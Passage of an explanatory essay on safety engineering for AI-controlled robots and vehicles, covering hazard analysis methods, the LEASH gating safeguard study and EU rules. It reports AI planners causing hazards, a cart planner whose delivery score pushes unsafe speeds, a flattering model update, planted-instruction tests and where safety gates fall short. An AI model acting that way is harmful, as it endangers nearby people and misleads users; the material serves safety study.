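where v is the cart's speed, a is its braking, t is the time it takes to react and d is the shortest distance at which a person might step out. With braking of 2 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a distance of 1.5 metres, the highest speed allowed is about 2.25 metres per second. Cart (c)'s planner could ask for 3, but the controller would refuse.

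This safeguard works against both software faults and wrong objectives, because it responds to a dangerous request from the planner regardless of the cause. It depends on accurate information, so a controller that relied on cart (a)'s stuck sensor would let the cart drive into the worker. Its response must also be safe in the circumstances, unlike Cruise's pull-over.

Updates raise a different problem, because a fault may appear only after thousands of hours on the road. Suppose a new release makes a car misbehave once in every 1,000 days of driving. A week-long trial would have a 19% chance of including an incident with 30 cars and an 88% chance with 300. The trial also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI tested its flattering update on a small group of users before releasing it widely, but judged the trial partly by their approval. The incidents after Waymo's school-bus correction suggest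 that repairs need the same scrutiny as new features.

### Should AI engineers keep using hardware methods?

Two standard methods of hardware safety are failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In an FMEA, engineers list each part, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. One entry for the cart might be "range sensor stuck at a high reading", with the effect "cart does not brake". In a fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

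Khlaaf considers these methods unsuitable for assessing AI systems, partly because they count random breakdowns, while learned models fail because of their design. Khlaaf adds that the methods focus on failing parts and so miss failures that emerge from the system as a whole. For cart (c), an engineer could list every way the sensor, brakes and computer might break without considering the score. The engineer might add "planner chooses too high a speed", but would need to have recognized that hazard already.

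Khlaaf would first assess the harm a whole system could do in a particular use, following system-level frameworks such as the US military's MIL-STD-882E. Khlaaf would keep FMEA for hardware components within that assessment. The dispute is therefore mostly about which parts of the assessment should use hardware methods.

There is a good case for keeping these methods in robots, whose parts break, as the reports on surgical robots show. The methods can also help engineers plan for a learned component's mistakes. A robotic cart needs another way to stop if its detector misses a person, whether because of a cracked lens or poor training data.

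A measured failure rate can stop being a good predictor when a system's surroundings change. Suppose a detector misses every worker in a dark jacket and nobody else. If 1 worker in 1,000 wears one, the miss rate will hold steady at 0.1%, and a manager could reasonably use that figure to predict next month's misses in the same warehouse. But if the company then issues dark winter jackets to everyone, the rate jumps to 100%, even though the detector hasn't changed. The rate at which sensors wear out also depends on their surroundings, but it seldom changes so abruptly.

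Khlaaf's paper leaves the likelihood of harm outside its scope and describes estimating failure probabilities in AI systems as an open problem, so its alternative does not supply better failure estimates. Engineers have good reason to keep using FMEA for parts that wear out, and to treat a learned model's failure rate as valid only for the conditions in which they measured it.

### Finding the missing constraint

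Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts. Its four steps, described in the *STPA Handbook*, can be applied to the warehouse cart.

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss here is an injured worker. The hazard is a cart that needs more room to stop than it has. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint, which is that the cart must always be able to stop before it reaches a place where someone might step out.
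2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Managers set delivery targets, the planner sets the speed and the braking module operates the brakes. Sensors report distances to the software, and staff may or may not report near misses to the managers.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. A command can be missing when someone needs it, present when it does harm, too early or too late, or too long or too short. The brake order might never come, or the planner might order 3 metres per second beside a blind corner. The brake order could also arrive 0.4 seconds late, or end before the cart has stopped.
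4. Work out how each unsafe action could happen. The brake order might be missing because the sensor is stuck. It might be late because a programmer confused feet with metres. The planner might order too high a speed because its score ignores near misses.

All three carts appear in the fourth step, including the one with no broken part or coding mistake. The second step also exposes a problem outside the cart. Managers who aren't told about near misses have no reason to question a score that increases deliveries.

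STPA does not produce a probability, so it can't replace the redundancy calculation. Its results also depend on what the analysts know. A team that had never heard of a rolling roadblock might leave it out of both the specification for a driverless car and the STPA analysis.

A team can enforce a constraint more reliably with a limit than with a penalty, because a planner can offset a penalty by making enough deliveries. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) describes the order of preference in ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety. Inherently safe design comes first, then protective devices, then information for users. For the cart, the team would first lower the top speed or lighten the body, then improve the sensors, then add a warning sign.

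### How far can people and trials help?

Nobody can list every constraint for a general-purpose robot, but the robot can ask a person when it is unsure. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot can overwhelm people by asking too often, and that its own uncertainty won't identify every dangerous situation. Both the robot and the person it asks can be confidently wrong. In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals.

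Reviewers also need to see something the machine's objective leaves out. A person who checks cart (c)'s delivery count will approve of it, but one who watches the aisle for an afternoon probably won't. Trials in real conditions are useful for the same reason. But Sinha and colleagues call real-world safety testing "unsafe by definition" as well as slow and expensive, and conclude that developers of general-purpose robots must rely heavily on simulations and other offline tests. Developers then have to show that the results carry over to real kitchens, which is difficult.

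Better hardware can extend these safeguards to more failures. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot without a sense of smell can't detect spoiled milk, however good its software. Soft materials reduce the damage when the other safeguards fail.

### LEASH, a safeguard for robots run by AI models

In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard for robot arms that general AI models control directly, using camera images to decide what the arm should do next. In trials without the safeguard, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. An ordinary collision check would have allowed both movements because neither involved a collision.

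LEASH adds a written safety policy and three checkpoints, or gates. The model that plans the robot's actions reads the policy, and so does a second, faster model that operates the gates. The planner has no standing permission to move the arm and needs approval at each stage:

- The task gate examines the user's instruction and the camera images before planning starts, and can end the task.
- The action gate examines each proposed action before it runs.
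- The commit gate pauses a longer action just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something, since the robot may not be able to undo either.

At each gate, the second model assigns a safety score between 0 and 1, and LEASH blocks anything whose score does not exceed a set threshold. If the second or third gate blocks something, the planner must try an alternative or stop.

Zhu and colleagues built 92 tasks in simulation and 13 for a physical robot arm. The tasks test whether the robot refuses harmful requests, plans safe routes, reacts to surprises such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket, ignores planted instructions, and remembers earlier warnings. Their harm rate is the share of runs that caused or could have caused harm, so carrying a knife over someone's hand counts even if the knife never falls.

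| Planner | Simulation, without LEASH | Simulation, with LEASH | Physical arm, without LEASH | Physical arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0.00% | 15.38% | 0.00% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 38.46% | 0.00% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 15.38% | 0.00% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 23.08% | 0.00% |
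| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 76.92% | 38.46% |

A robot can avoid all harm by doing nothing, so Zhu and colleagues also measured how often it acted both safely and successfully. For GPT-6 Astra in simulation, this share rose from 78.99% to 80.80%, and for GPT-6 Luna it rose from 23.19% to 51.09%. The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, caused no harm in a smaller set of simulated tasks but succeeded safely in only 28.2% of its runs. LEASH added about four seconds to runs that averaged four minutes, and the gates cost about half a cent per run.

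The simulation results are fairly strong evidence because each figure comes from 276 runs. The physical results are much weaker evidence, with only 13 runs per figure. A planner with no harmful runs in 13 could still have a true harm rate of up to about 21%. GPT-6 Astra's improvement on the physical arm is a difference of only two runs.

Some of the improvement may also come from the written policy alone, because the planners in the comparison runs had neither the gates nor the policy. Zhu and colleagues did not test the two separately because that would have taken thousands more runs. Both seem to have contributed, since their logs show that the task gate stopped about half of the unsafe requests in simulation and the stronger planners refused the rest themselves. If a planner becomes safer when given written rules, part of the original problem was an incomplete instruction, as with the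 robot told to "clean the kitchen".

The gates share some of the planner's weaknesses. They use the same cameras and follow the same policy, so a hazard missing from the policy may get past both. The commit gate covers only opening the gripper and pouring, so other dangers can develop unobserved during a long action. Because the gates check decisions, they can do little about poor control of the arm. GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 struck the table in physical trials, and Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the harm these models caused to unstable movement.

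The safest planners also had trouble working near people. On the physical arm, the four planners with no harmful runs under LEASH safely completed 11 of the 13 tasks, but none of them managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or pass someone a small knife. Refusing to hand over a knife is harmless in a test, but a robot that can't work beside people is of limited use in a kitchen or a hospital.

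### What do standards and the law require?

Standards bodies have mostly written a separate standard for each cause of failure. IEC 61508 and its adaptation for road vehicles, ISO 26262, cover malfunctions, and ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies such as weak perception. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles, including their training data. ISO 10218:2025 sets requirements for industrial robots and the workplaces where companies install them, including protective stops, guarding and safe contact with people.

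These standards are usually voluntary, but in the EU a product that follows an officially listed "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. General standards have also been slow to cover AI. Becker and colleagues found in 2021 that IEC 61508 did not address the particular features of AI systems, let alone systems that keep learning.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, so the older Machinery Directive still governs machines in December 2026. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation*, the new rules require an independent assessor, called a notified body, to certify machines whose safety functions use machine learning or whose behaviour evolves by itself.

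The AI Act adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy for "high-risk" systems. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties and removed machinery from the products they will apply to directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

| Rule | Main cause it addresses | Position in December 2026 |
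|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hardware and software malfunctions in vehicles | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 21448 | Weak perception and other limits without a malfunction | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors in vehicles' AI components | Voluntary specification |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Dangerous robot movement, including from control faults | Voluntary standard |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machine hazards, whatever the cause | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
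| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Poor data, inaccuracy and weak oversight | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | The same | Duties apply from 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements for machinery | The same | Commission must have them apply by 2 August 2028 |

Cars are also regulated separately. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

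The change for machinery addresses the overlap between the AI Act and the machinery rules, which Perlo and colleagues had called "confusing and tangled". But Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the change leaves workers in limbo for two years. In their hypothetical example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, the emergency brake never engages, and no record exists to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

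"Limbo" is a little strong, because general machinery law still applies and the AI duties for such products would not have started before August 2028 under the new timetable. Ståhl and Romani are more convincing when they say that standards cannot create protections missing from the law. The standards are also late. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards for the Act, on quality management.

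The amended Act's wording covers malfunctions better than wrong objectives. An AI system used only for matters such as "performance optimisation" that do not affect safety is not a safety component, unless its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger people. Cart (c)'s speed planner probably counts as a safety component, since a malfunction in it could hurt someone. But the cart is dangerous even when the planner works as designed. The general duty to assess a machine's risks is more likely to reveal this danger, provided the manufacturer considers how fast the planner will drive the cart.

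The product rules mostly do not cover software-only AI agents. An agent that copies last week's figures into a stock report is not a machine or part of one, and stock reports are not among the Act's listed high-risk uses. Unless a contract or another law requires checks, the company using the agent decides whether to check the figures.
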